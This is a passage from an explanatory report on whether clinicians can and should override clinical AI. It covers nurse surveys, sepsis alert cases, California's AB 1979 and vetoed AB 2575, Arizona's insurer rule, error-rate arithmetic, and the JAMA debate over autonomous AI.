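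State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, would have to apply that distinction. On 12 November, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national organisation, published the proceedings of a joint forum. According to the announcement, *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (reposted by cfelixcpa, 2026), the proceedings set out lessons and priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. They record a discussion and are not policy for either organisation. KFF reports that the Federation had also convened a workgroup in October to start developing recommendations for boards.

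The boards' eventual view could matter more to an individual doctor than anything the AMA adopts, because a board can take away her licence. If software cannot hold a licence, a board can only discipline the humans involved when an agent makes a mistake. That would recreate the moral crumple zone unless the boards also consider who controlled the agent.

### The clinician as the weak link

Medical Protection is a member-owned organisation that defends doctors, dentists and other health professionals against claims and complaints. Its guidance on AI has two parts. INFORMED guides ethical decisions about using AI, and RECORDS covers how to document an AI-assisted decision and the clinical reasons for it. Rattan (2025) explains in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that INFORMED, like most current frameworks, relies on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off the software's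 output.

Rattan, who advises the organisation, then questions that reliance, which assumes that the human is the most reliable part of the process because they supply judgment and context. But clinicians make mistakes, particularly when they are tired, rushed or under commercial pressure, and Medical Protection sees the resulting claims. Some AI systems already match dentists at finding decay on X-rays. As the software improves, clinicians who correct it may introduce more errors than they remove.

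Rattan sees a need for clinicians to stay in the loop for now, because current systems lack transparency and can reproduce bias in their training data, and because clinicians are still needed to discuss uncertainty and obtain consent. Rattan describes a role that develops in stages, from verifying outputs, to interpreting them for a particular patient, to "enablement" as AI becomes more autonomous. Rattan expects that the question will eventually be whether to redesign the loop itself.

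This is a personal commentary, not a change in Medical Protection's guidance. Its argument concerns whether override makes care safer, and a defender of the override answer could accept all of it. An overseer whose corrections do more harm than good is a bad overseer, but she still has the power that the override answer requires. The argument could, however, weaken the original reason for wanting that power, which was to reduce harm.

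### How the positions compare

| Text | Status | Power to override | Information | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIA, 2026 positions | Proposal | Not in the definition; experts must have influence in all four loops | Detailed minimum requirements | Organisational; liability left to policymakers |
| AMA, standing policy | Adopted | A physician able to intervene or override, with few exceptions | Long list of developer disclosures | Whoever can best know and avert the risk |
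| AMA, June policies on clinical tools | Adopted | Treating physician directs autonomous tools | Enough for sound clinical decisions | Subject to appropriate liability rules |
| AMA, agentic AI framework | Voluntary guidance | Depends on evidence and risk; oversight may be institutional | Evidence of performance and safety | Follows authority, control and knowledge |
| AMA, 9 November policy | Adopted, as a call for new laws | Protects doctors who decline advice | Not its subject | Vendor, manufacturer or distributor, for defective products |
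| Medical Protection, INFORMED and RECORDS | Voluntary guidance | Clinician signs off outputs | Records the clinical rationale | Clinician documents decisions |

The American texts agree most on information. AMIA and the AMA both want developers to disclose training data, limitations and validation results. Both published their 2026 texts while ONC was removing a federal rule that required many of the same disclosures. The texts disagree more about who must hold power and over what.

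The bodies represent different groups, which probably explains part of this. The AMA represents doctors, who risk losing both lawsuits and work. A rule that only a licensed physician counts as a qualified human protects patients from unqualified reviewers, but it also keeps physicians' work from going to nurses and software. Making vendors liable protects doctors more directly. AMIA's members tend to design, select and monitor clinical software, and three of its four loops describe that kind of work. Medical Protection helps clinicians respond to claims, so it has good reason to want a written record of why a clinician agreed or disagreed with the software.

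These interests are a reason for caution when a body concludes that oversight depends on the people it represents, though they don't make the positions wrong.

The documents also address different kinds of software. AMIA's positions are mainly about decision support, where a clinician usually decides whether to act on the output, so the freedom to disregard advice hardly needs mentioning. The AMA's October framework is about software that may act before a clinician does. A definition that omits override does little harm for decision support, but for software that may act first, it leaves open whether anyone can stop an order before it reaches the patient.

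## Whether clinicians who may override can do so in practice

A hospital can permit its nurses to reject an alert but run its wards in a way that means few would dare to. That hospital has human oversight if formal permission is enough. But Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight requires a real ability to override, so it matters what happens to nurses who try to reject an alert they think is wrong.

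### A sepsis alert at UC Davis

In June 2023, Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after a flag, that she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and raise his costs, and the test was negative.

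The hospital described its rules differently. It said that protocols such as the blood test are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the doctor. It also said that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

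The two accounts conflict on whether Beebe had to draw the blood, but in both a nurse who disagrees calls a doctor. Even with the hospital's exception, a cautious nurse could worry that a manager won't see a skipped test as a judgment call, since prompt testing for sepsis is ordinarily good care. Even if the policy is as lenient as the hospital says, a nurse who believes otherwise will still draw the blood.

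Beebe described something like the protocol ward without the explanations, while the hospital described something closer to the score-only ward, where a nurse may dismiss an alert but cannot see what it is based on. The negative test doesn't settle who was right about the protocol, because a hospital that wants a sensitive alert expects many false alarms.

### What nurses report in surveys

National Nurses United, a US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So of the roughly 250 nurses who had faced such a prompt, about 40 said they could override it without permission.

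The union campaigns on this issue, and Becker's does not report how the union recruited respondents. If it invited its own members, nurses with a complaint were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the 24% and perhaps the share who could not override. The survey is better evidence that some hospitals deny nurses the power to override than of how many do.

A newer survey came closer to measuring whether clinicians can override AI in practice. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and 38% said they felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points, which would still leave the figure below half.

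Other nurses are more positive. In a 2026 survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, 46% of nurses said AI enhances their autonomy, compared with 37% of physicians, according to the press release *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026). Elsevier sells clinical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. The survey question covered AI in general, including tools that nurses choose to consult, and a nurse could value those while resenting an alert she has to obey. In the same survey, 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflect their views.

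All three surveys asked nurses for their impressions. None of them counted how often nurses rejected an output or what happened when they did.

### Rank and protocols

A protocol can turn advice into an order before it reaches the person at the bedside. *AI enters the exam room*, in Scientific American, describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

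The hospital would not discuss the case, but said it sees AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it. That may accurately describe the software, which only displayed a flag. But a superior had given Hart an instruction, so he could not reject the alert without defying her. By refusing, he avoided giving the fluids himself, but this didn't cancel the order. The charge nurse could have asked someone else, and the patient's treatment changed because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

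Clinicians may not always be free to disregard advisory software. If a nurse's employer writes the software's recommendation into a protocol, she may have a duty to follow it, even though a regulator examining the product would find only a recommendation.

Some protocols require staff only to examine the patient after an alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser said that decisions remain with its care teams, and Mitchell's account is consistent with that, since the nurse decides what to do after examining the patient. But evaluating every alert takes time she would otherwise spend on patients she already knows to be at high risk.

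Hospitals can also design alerts that leave more to the nurse's judgment. Becker's describes Concern, a tool from Columbia University that estimates a patient's risk from how closely nurses are watching them and from notes such as "seems off". At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a raised score prompts the nurse to work out what is going on. She has little to override, because the alert does not commit her to any treatment.

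In other cases, staff cannot find anyone with the power to override. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She works a shift she had asked not to work, because after a week of trying she could not find anyone able to change the scheduling software's decision. The story illustrates a kind of complaint but is not evidence of how common it is.

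Nurses who cannot override an alert may still influence whether the hospital keeps the tool, a kind of power over the system that an auditor can also have. UC Davis piloted BioButton, a chest sensor, for about a year. Beebe, who is also a California Nurses Association representative, had asked management for a formal discussion before the pilot, as the union's contract allowed. Beebe found the sensor's alerts too vague to act on, and the hospital decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

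### The cost of disagreeing

Agreeing with software usually takes less work than disagreeing with it. In the thyroid example, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues gave in the *BMJ*, the doctor who overrides the AI tool has to reassure the patient and document her reasons. They argue that the "clinician in the loop" model comes from engineering and rests on the fragile assumption that people already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch a complex system's errors.

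Nurses in the Black Book survey described similar burdens. TechTarget reports that 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. About half said their employers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which is worrying because a hospital that doesn't hear about near misses is less likely to find out that its software is at fault.

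It is debatable whether deterrents like these take away the power to override or only make it unpleasant to use. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one. By that standard, a nurse who could refuse a blood test and risk a reprimand has causal power, and Hart had some, since he used it. The threat of discipline weakens her willingness to act, which falls under their condition of fitting intentions. They would deny that her power was real only if refusing made no difference, for instance because the charge nurse always sends somebody else to do the test.

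This classification affects the remedy. A nurse without access to the order screen needs access, but access will achieve little for a nurse who holds back because she fears a disciplinary hearing. The classification may matter little to a patient, because many doubtful treatments will go ahead if nurses override only when they are certain enough to risk their jobs.

Over time, penalising clinicians who disagree with AI may also weaken their ability to do so. Clinicians quoted in Becker's warned that colleagues penalised for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, noticed that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. This is one trainer's impression, and the nurses may have trusted the algorithm simply because they had less experience.

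Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in their *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026, arguing that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. Pakenham-Walsh's summary gives three reasons:

- AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no earlier practice could.
- Some harms fall mainly on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a model of oversight built around one supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss them.
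- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

Only the third reason concerns whether a clinician can use her authority. The second would remain even if she had unlimited time and no fear of her manager, because she sees patients one at a time and not the pattern across thousands. According to the viewpoint, clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have so many patients that oversight requiring someone to be continuously available is unrealistic and may even add to the risk. One remedy it proposes is to treat AI as one voice in a clinical discussion. That would make disagreement more normal, but discussion takes time, which these clinicians lack.

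### Approval in batches

Health insurers have gone furthest in separating the authority to approve a decision from the work of judging it. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes how an AI system at a large insurer may generate thousands of recommendations a day, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, check the rest for irregularities, and approve the whole batch. The system then records a reviewer's name and a time for every decision.

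A clinician who reviews AI recommendations may have complete authority to reject any of them, but she cannot use it on a case she hasn't read. If she approves 600 recommendations in a two-hour session, she has an average of twelve seconds for each. She spends most of the session on the complex ones, so the others get less than that.

Knight's article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to insurers. Knight favors a system that preserves the exact data and rules behind each decision. This would help a patient who appeals months later, but it would not give the reviewer more time. Knight also says that hospitals, unlike insurers, have low enough volumes for a doctor to examine each recommendation in detail. The nurses' accounts suggest that this overstates how much scrutiny is possible in hospitals.

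### What California's AB 1979 requires

A California law signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever clinical decision support informs a patient's care. These organisations also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

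California's bill AB 1979 was originally much stricter. Its sponsor, the California Nurses Association, wanted a "human in command" and rejected arrangements in which AI does the substantive work and a clinician signs it off, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), a pre-vote analysis for members. Three other analyses show how the bill's main duty changed: the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) and the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

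| Version | Main duty on hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Not to use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
| 9 April | Not to use AI to replace that judgment |
| 23 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional *exercises* independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
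| 2 July | To take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional *retains the ability to exercise* independent judgment |

The final law keeps the July duty almost word for word. Opponents had called the stricter versions unworkable. The California Medical Association said the ban on replacing judgment would effectively prohibit AI in core clinical work, even under a doctor's direct supervision. A coalition that included Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic objected that the April duty would force them to create new paperwork to show independent judgment. The California Hospital Association became neutral after the changes, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

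The April version would have made rubber-stamping unlawful, because a nurse who clicks through every alert is not exercising judgment. The final version allows her to do so as long as she could have done otherwise. Holland & Knight's summary obscures this difference by describing a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgment. The weaker wording is defensible, since an employer can create the conditions for independent judgment but cannot easily check that an employee has exercised it.

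The weaker wording fits poorly with the evidence that Assembly Member Mia Bonta, the bill's author, gave for AB 1979. Bonta cited the *JAMA* experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate. Those clinicians already had the ability that the bill protects, since they were free to reject the model's predictions.

### What the law leaves undefined

AB 1979 defines a clinic, a health facility and a clinical decision support system, but not "reasonable steps", "independent professional judgment" or the "ability" to exercise it. Its new section on clinical AI doesn't mention overriding, time, staffing or retaliation. A court or licensing board will therefore have to decide whether a nurse with eleven patients and a disapproving manager still has the ability to exercise independent judgment.

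The UC Davis case shows why it matters how the law is interpreted. The law protects "a licensed health care provider, acting within their scope of practice". If this phrase covers every provider whose care the software informs, a hospital that makes a nurse follow an alert she thinks is wrong may be breaking the law. If protecting one such provider is enough, the hospital can argue that the doctor she has to call is that provider. Even on the broader reading, it might argue that declining a sepsis protocol is outside a nurse's scope of practice.

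Enforcement is also uncertain. The July version specified penalties for licensed facilities and clinics. The final text specifies no penalty for hospitals, although it preserves remedies under other laws. It puts violations by physicians under the state's medical boards and lets licensing boards seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the Medical Board of California expected only minor costs from enforcing the July version, unless it went to court for an injunction. It is also unclear whether the law bans any AI now in use. Spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' association gave no examples, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the *Mercury News*.

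A companion law, SB 503, will provide some of the information needed for that judgment. From January 2027, developers must give California hospitals documentation on a tool's training data, performance, intended uses and foreseeable risks. The federal disclosure rule lapses just before then.

### The protection that California vetoed

Newsom vetoed AB 2575, the bill that dealt most directly with what clinicians risk by disagreeing with software. It would have stopped employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding a clinical decision support system or for relying on one. Assembly Member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that health workers were in a "double bind" because they were blamed if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. The bill would also have prevented developers and hospitals from escaping liability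 by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software.

The California Hospital Association objected that the bill would shield clinicians from any remedial action even when their override harmed a patient. A committee of the state's behavioural sciences board had a similar concern. Legislators then amended the bill to make clear that workers must still meet the standard of care and use independent judgment (California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Under the amended bill, a nurse who ignored an alert without looking at the patient could still have faced discipline.

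That amendment met most of the objection but left a problem of proof. According to Holland & Knight's summary of his veto message, Newsom called the "solely based on" test impractical and noted that the labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second point is hard to answer, because nobody can decide whether a hospital punished a nurse for overriding an alert or for poor care without knowing whether the override was poor care.

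California will therefore protect clinicians' ability to disagree with software but will not expressly protect them from punishment for doing so. A nurse could argue that "reasonable steps" must include not disciplining staff for honest disagreement, but she would have to risk her job to test that argument. From July 2027, another new law, SB 947, will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. A hospital could not then punish a nurse just because a dashboard showed that she rejected too many alerts, but it could if a manager had also read her file.

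### Arizona's rule for insurers

Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, bars health insurers from refusing a claim or a prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity until a medical director has individually reviewed the denial. According to Knight, the director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

These duties are close to the two that California's legislators removed from AB 1979. The Arizona law requires someone to exercise judgment, while California's requires only that someone be able to. Arizona's requirement of individual review also seems to rule out approving denials in batches. The Arizona law applies only to denials, so software can still approve claims on its own. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken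 denial can leave a patient without treatment.

The rule does not guarantee a careful review. As Knight describes it, it sets no minimum time, so a director who spends half a minute on each file has still reviewed the files individually. But a patient can check who made the decision and what information that person had, because the insurer must be able to identify both.

Hospitals could not easily adopt the same rule for alerts. An insurer can usually hold a denial until a doctor has read the file, and if the doctor is slow, the insurer bears some of the inconvenience. Holding a sepsis alert until a doctor has individually reviewed the case delays treatment for patients who really have sepsis. A hospital that wanted both speed and judgment would have to let bedside nurses decide, and support them when they decide against the software.

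## Whether overriding makes decisions better

A hospital that encourages nurses to reject alerts they think are wrong should know how often those nurses are right. The argument for giving people the power to override was that it would reduce harm. If clinicians' overrides cause more harm than they prevent, that argument fails, and it becomes harder to define oversight by the power to override.

### The break-even point

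Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient should get an antibiotic. Three rates determine whether a human reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions:

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

Review helps only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and she corrects a share *h* of its errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions, then *e* × *h* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

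Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong outputs and overturns 5% of the right ones fixes 60 errors and introduces 45, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 85. If a better system gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewer fixes 12 errors and introduces 49. To reduce errors overall, she would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the right outputs.

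| *e* | *h* | *f* | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 100 | 85 |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 20 | 57 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 20 | 18 |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 20 | 24 |

As software improves, it becomes harder to make its decisions better by overriding them, partly because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions that an override could spoil. The remaining errors may also be subtle, which would lower *h*, as in the last row.

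In a yes-or-no decision, every override either fixes an error or creates one. The condition is therefore that more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. A hospital can check this by auditing a sample of them.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed case of sepsis is usually worse than a needless dose of antibiotic. If each error the reviewer fixed would have done ten times the harm of each one she introduces, she could overturn up to about 12% of the better system's right outputs without increasing the total harm. When there are more than two options, she can replace one wrong answer with another, so only changes to the right answer count towards *h*.

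### Medication alerts

Doctors override most medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated a pooled rate of 79.8% for alerts about drug interactions. In this research, overriding an alert means disregarding it and keeping the prescription that triggered it.

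Some of these overrides easily pass the break-even test. Researchers examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and judged 81.6% appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 study insights into physicians overriding decision support alerts in EHRs*. The inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be followed by a possible or definite injury from the drug.

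Overrides of kidney alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may be unsafe for a patient with poor kidney function, did much worse in an outpatient study. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. In a sample of 289 overrides, only 29.4% were appropriate. By the more-than-half rule, these doctors would have done better to follow the alerts they overrode.

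The results also vary widely for a single kind of alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Raters within each study mostly agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alert systems and the researchers' criteria.

An "appropriate" override doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. A doctor who keeps two interacting drugs and promises to monitor the patient may have learned something useful from a correct warning. But she may not follow through, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues found assessed clinical outcomes.

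*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) provides enough data to calculate all three rates. It reports a review of the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Of these alerts, 354 did not suit the patient, so *e* was 93%. Doctors overrode 340 of the unsuitable alerts, so *h* was 96%. But they also overrode 15 of the 28 suitable ones, so *f* was 54%.

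Overriding was clearly worthwhile there, because nearly all the alerts were wrong. With the same values of *h* and *f*, it would have done net harm if fewer than about 36% of the alerts had been wrong. Doctors would probably override less if the alerts improved, but Park and colleagues suspect that doctors who get many useless alerts learn to override out of habit.

The figures are rough because Park and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of alert that doctors often override, the value of *f* rests on 28 cases, and the reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair. The study also shows that a hospital can easily miscount how many alerts doctors accept. Its computer log listed 182 of the alerts as accepted, but in many of those cases the doctor had prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours.

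### What doctors do with wrong advice

Medication alerts are easy to dismiss because doctors have learned to expect little from them. Advice that doctors trust creates the opposite problem, a low *h*. Dratsch and colleagues measured *h* directly in their mammogram experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time.

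Training does not remove the effect. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group, the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the chatbot's suggestions. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, even though about 30% of participants did not open the chatbot.

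A larger 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating, derived from three other language models, for its advice on each case. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

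This is good evidence that information about a particular output can help a doctor judge it, although the heat maps in the *JAMA* experiment did little. But the traffic light only works if the other models don't make the same mistake. The reasoning score also doesn't separate *h* from *f*, so the cues may have helped physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice, or both.

Experiments like this include far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. When half the advice is wrong, overriding improves decisions overall as long as doctors override wrong advice more often than correct advice, which almost any attentive doctor can manage. At an error rate of 2%, they have to be more than 49 times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice. A physician who became more suspicious after seeing the cues would do well in the experiment but might do harm on a ward.

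*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made people much less accurate than they were without AI. Whether people gain overall then depends mostly on how often the advice is right.

Doctors do not always copy what a chatbot produces. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers checked doctors' clinical notes for signs of copying. They could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The doctors who used the chatbot seem to have kept their own judgment, but the comparison doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they would have caught.

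### Errors that produce no alert

The formula treats every output alike, including the absence of an alert for a patient the software classifies as safe. In practice, a nurse gets a prompt to review the output only when there is an alert.

The best-known example is an older sepsis model from Epic, the American medical records company. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model sent alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

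Per 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model produced about 180 alerts, of which about 22 were correct, and missed the other 44 cases. A nurse who judged every alert perfectly would spare about 158 patients needless treatment by overriding the false alerts, but her overrides would not help the 44 patients the model missed. Someone would have to notice that those patients were ill without the software's help.

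The model is old, and newer tools perform better. But any alert with a threshold will leave some sick patients below it, and overriding alerts can correct only the false alarms. To reduce the misses, a hospital has to examine patients independently of the score, or compare past scores with patients' outcomes and change the threshold or the model.

### AI alone and doctors with AI

If reviewers usually improved on AI, doctors working with it should beat the AI working alone. Many experiments have found the reverse.

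In an influential early trial, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

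However, these physicians could ask the model questions or ignore it, much as they might use a textbook, and were not reviewing its answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from questions they never asked rather than good answers they rejected. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model.

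Pooled results are similar. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did significantly worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

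Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports two more figures from what appears to be the same review. Clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Doctors therefore tend to do better with AI, but they often don't improve on a good AI's results.

One exception is a *Nature Medicine* study of difficult treatment decisions, in which doctors using a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

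Doctors can improve the decisions of an AI that outperforms them if they make different mistakes from it and can tell when they are likely to be right. Hindustan Times reports that MIRA, an autonomous system tested on 311 simulated records, diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians. A physician who corrected 60% of MIRA's errors would improve its results as long as she wrongly changed fewer than about 8% of its correct diagnoses. The pooled results suggest that people seldom correct so selectively, but they are averages over many tasks and ways of dividing the work.

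### Loss of skill

Catching errors takes skill, and using AI may erode it. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by Ong, Merle and colleagues, cites a study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When they worked without the AI again, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they started using it. Ong and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible dependence. The finding concerns one visual task, so it doesn't show that doctors lose diagnostic skill in general.

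If the effect is widespread, *h* will fall over the years even if the software stays the same. A hospital might introduce an AI tool when its doctors can catch most of the errors, and still count on their review a decade later when they no longer can. Younger doctors may never acquire the skill.

Airlines faced the same problem with autopilots. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 failed to notice that they had set the automatic throttle wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. Pilots now practise flying by hand when conditions allow, and EU rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

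Ong and colleagues want doctors to do something similar, by doing a minimum amount of work without AI and practising with simulated AI failures and unannounced breaks from the software. They also want hospitals to measure how well doctors perform unaided, which hospitals rarely do after training. The UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease is an exception, since it regularly tests the people who grade its images.

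If the AI is better than the doctors, patients whose doctors work without it for training get worse care that day. A hospital can avoid most of this harm by having doctors practice on past cases or by letting the AI check their answers before anyone acts on them.

### The *JAMA* viewpoint

The most prominent argument against keeping doctors in the loop appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine. They list five: getting relevant information from patients, working out the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They write that having people in or on the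 loop to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

Emanuel and colleagues make the break-even argument and add a forecast that *e* will keep falling as AI improves and *h* will fall as doctors lose skill. They also have a reason to expect a high *f*. Medical Economics reports that they cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

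The same doctor can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. She may reject good advice when it conflicts with her first impression and accept bad advice on a case where she has no firm view. Both habits make review less useful.

Two contributors to the viewpoint have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a post about Curai's mission, which was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Curai still keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. These interests are a reason to check how Emanuel and colleagues chose and described the evidence, though they don't refute the argument.

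John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected to the evidence for the thesis and to the idea of medicine behind the thesis. TecnoAndroid reports that Whyte called several of the studies simulations rather than blinded experiments and argued that some do not support the thesis. Whyte also cited research from February 2026 in which most patients could not communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction concerns the next four years.

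Whyte asked whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine, and called medicine "an art" (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). This doesn't answer the argument about override. Comforting a patient and discussing which risks she would accept are important parts of a doctor's work, but a doctor can do both without changing the AI's diagnosis. The AMA also has its own interests in this question.

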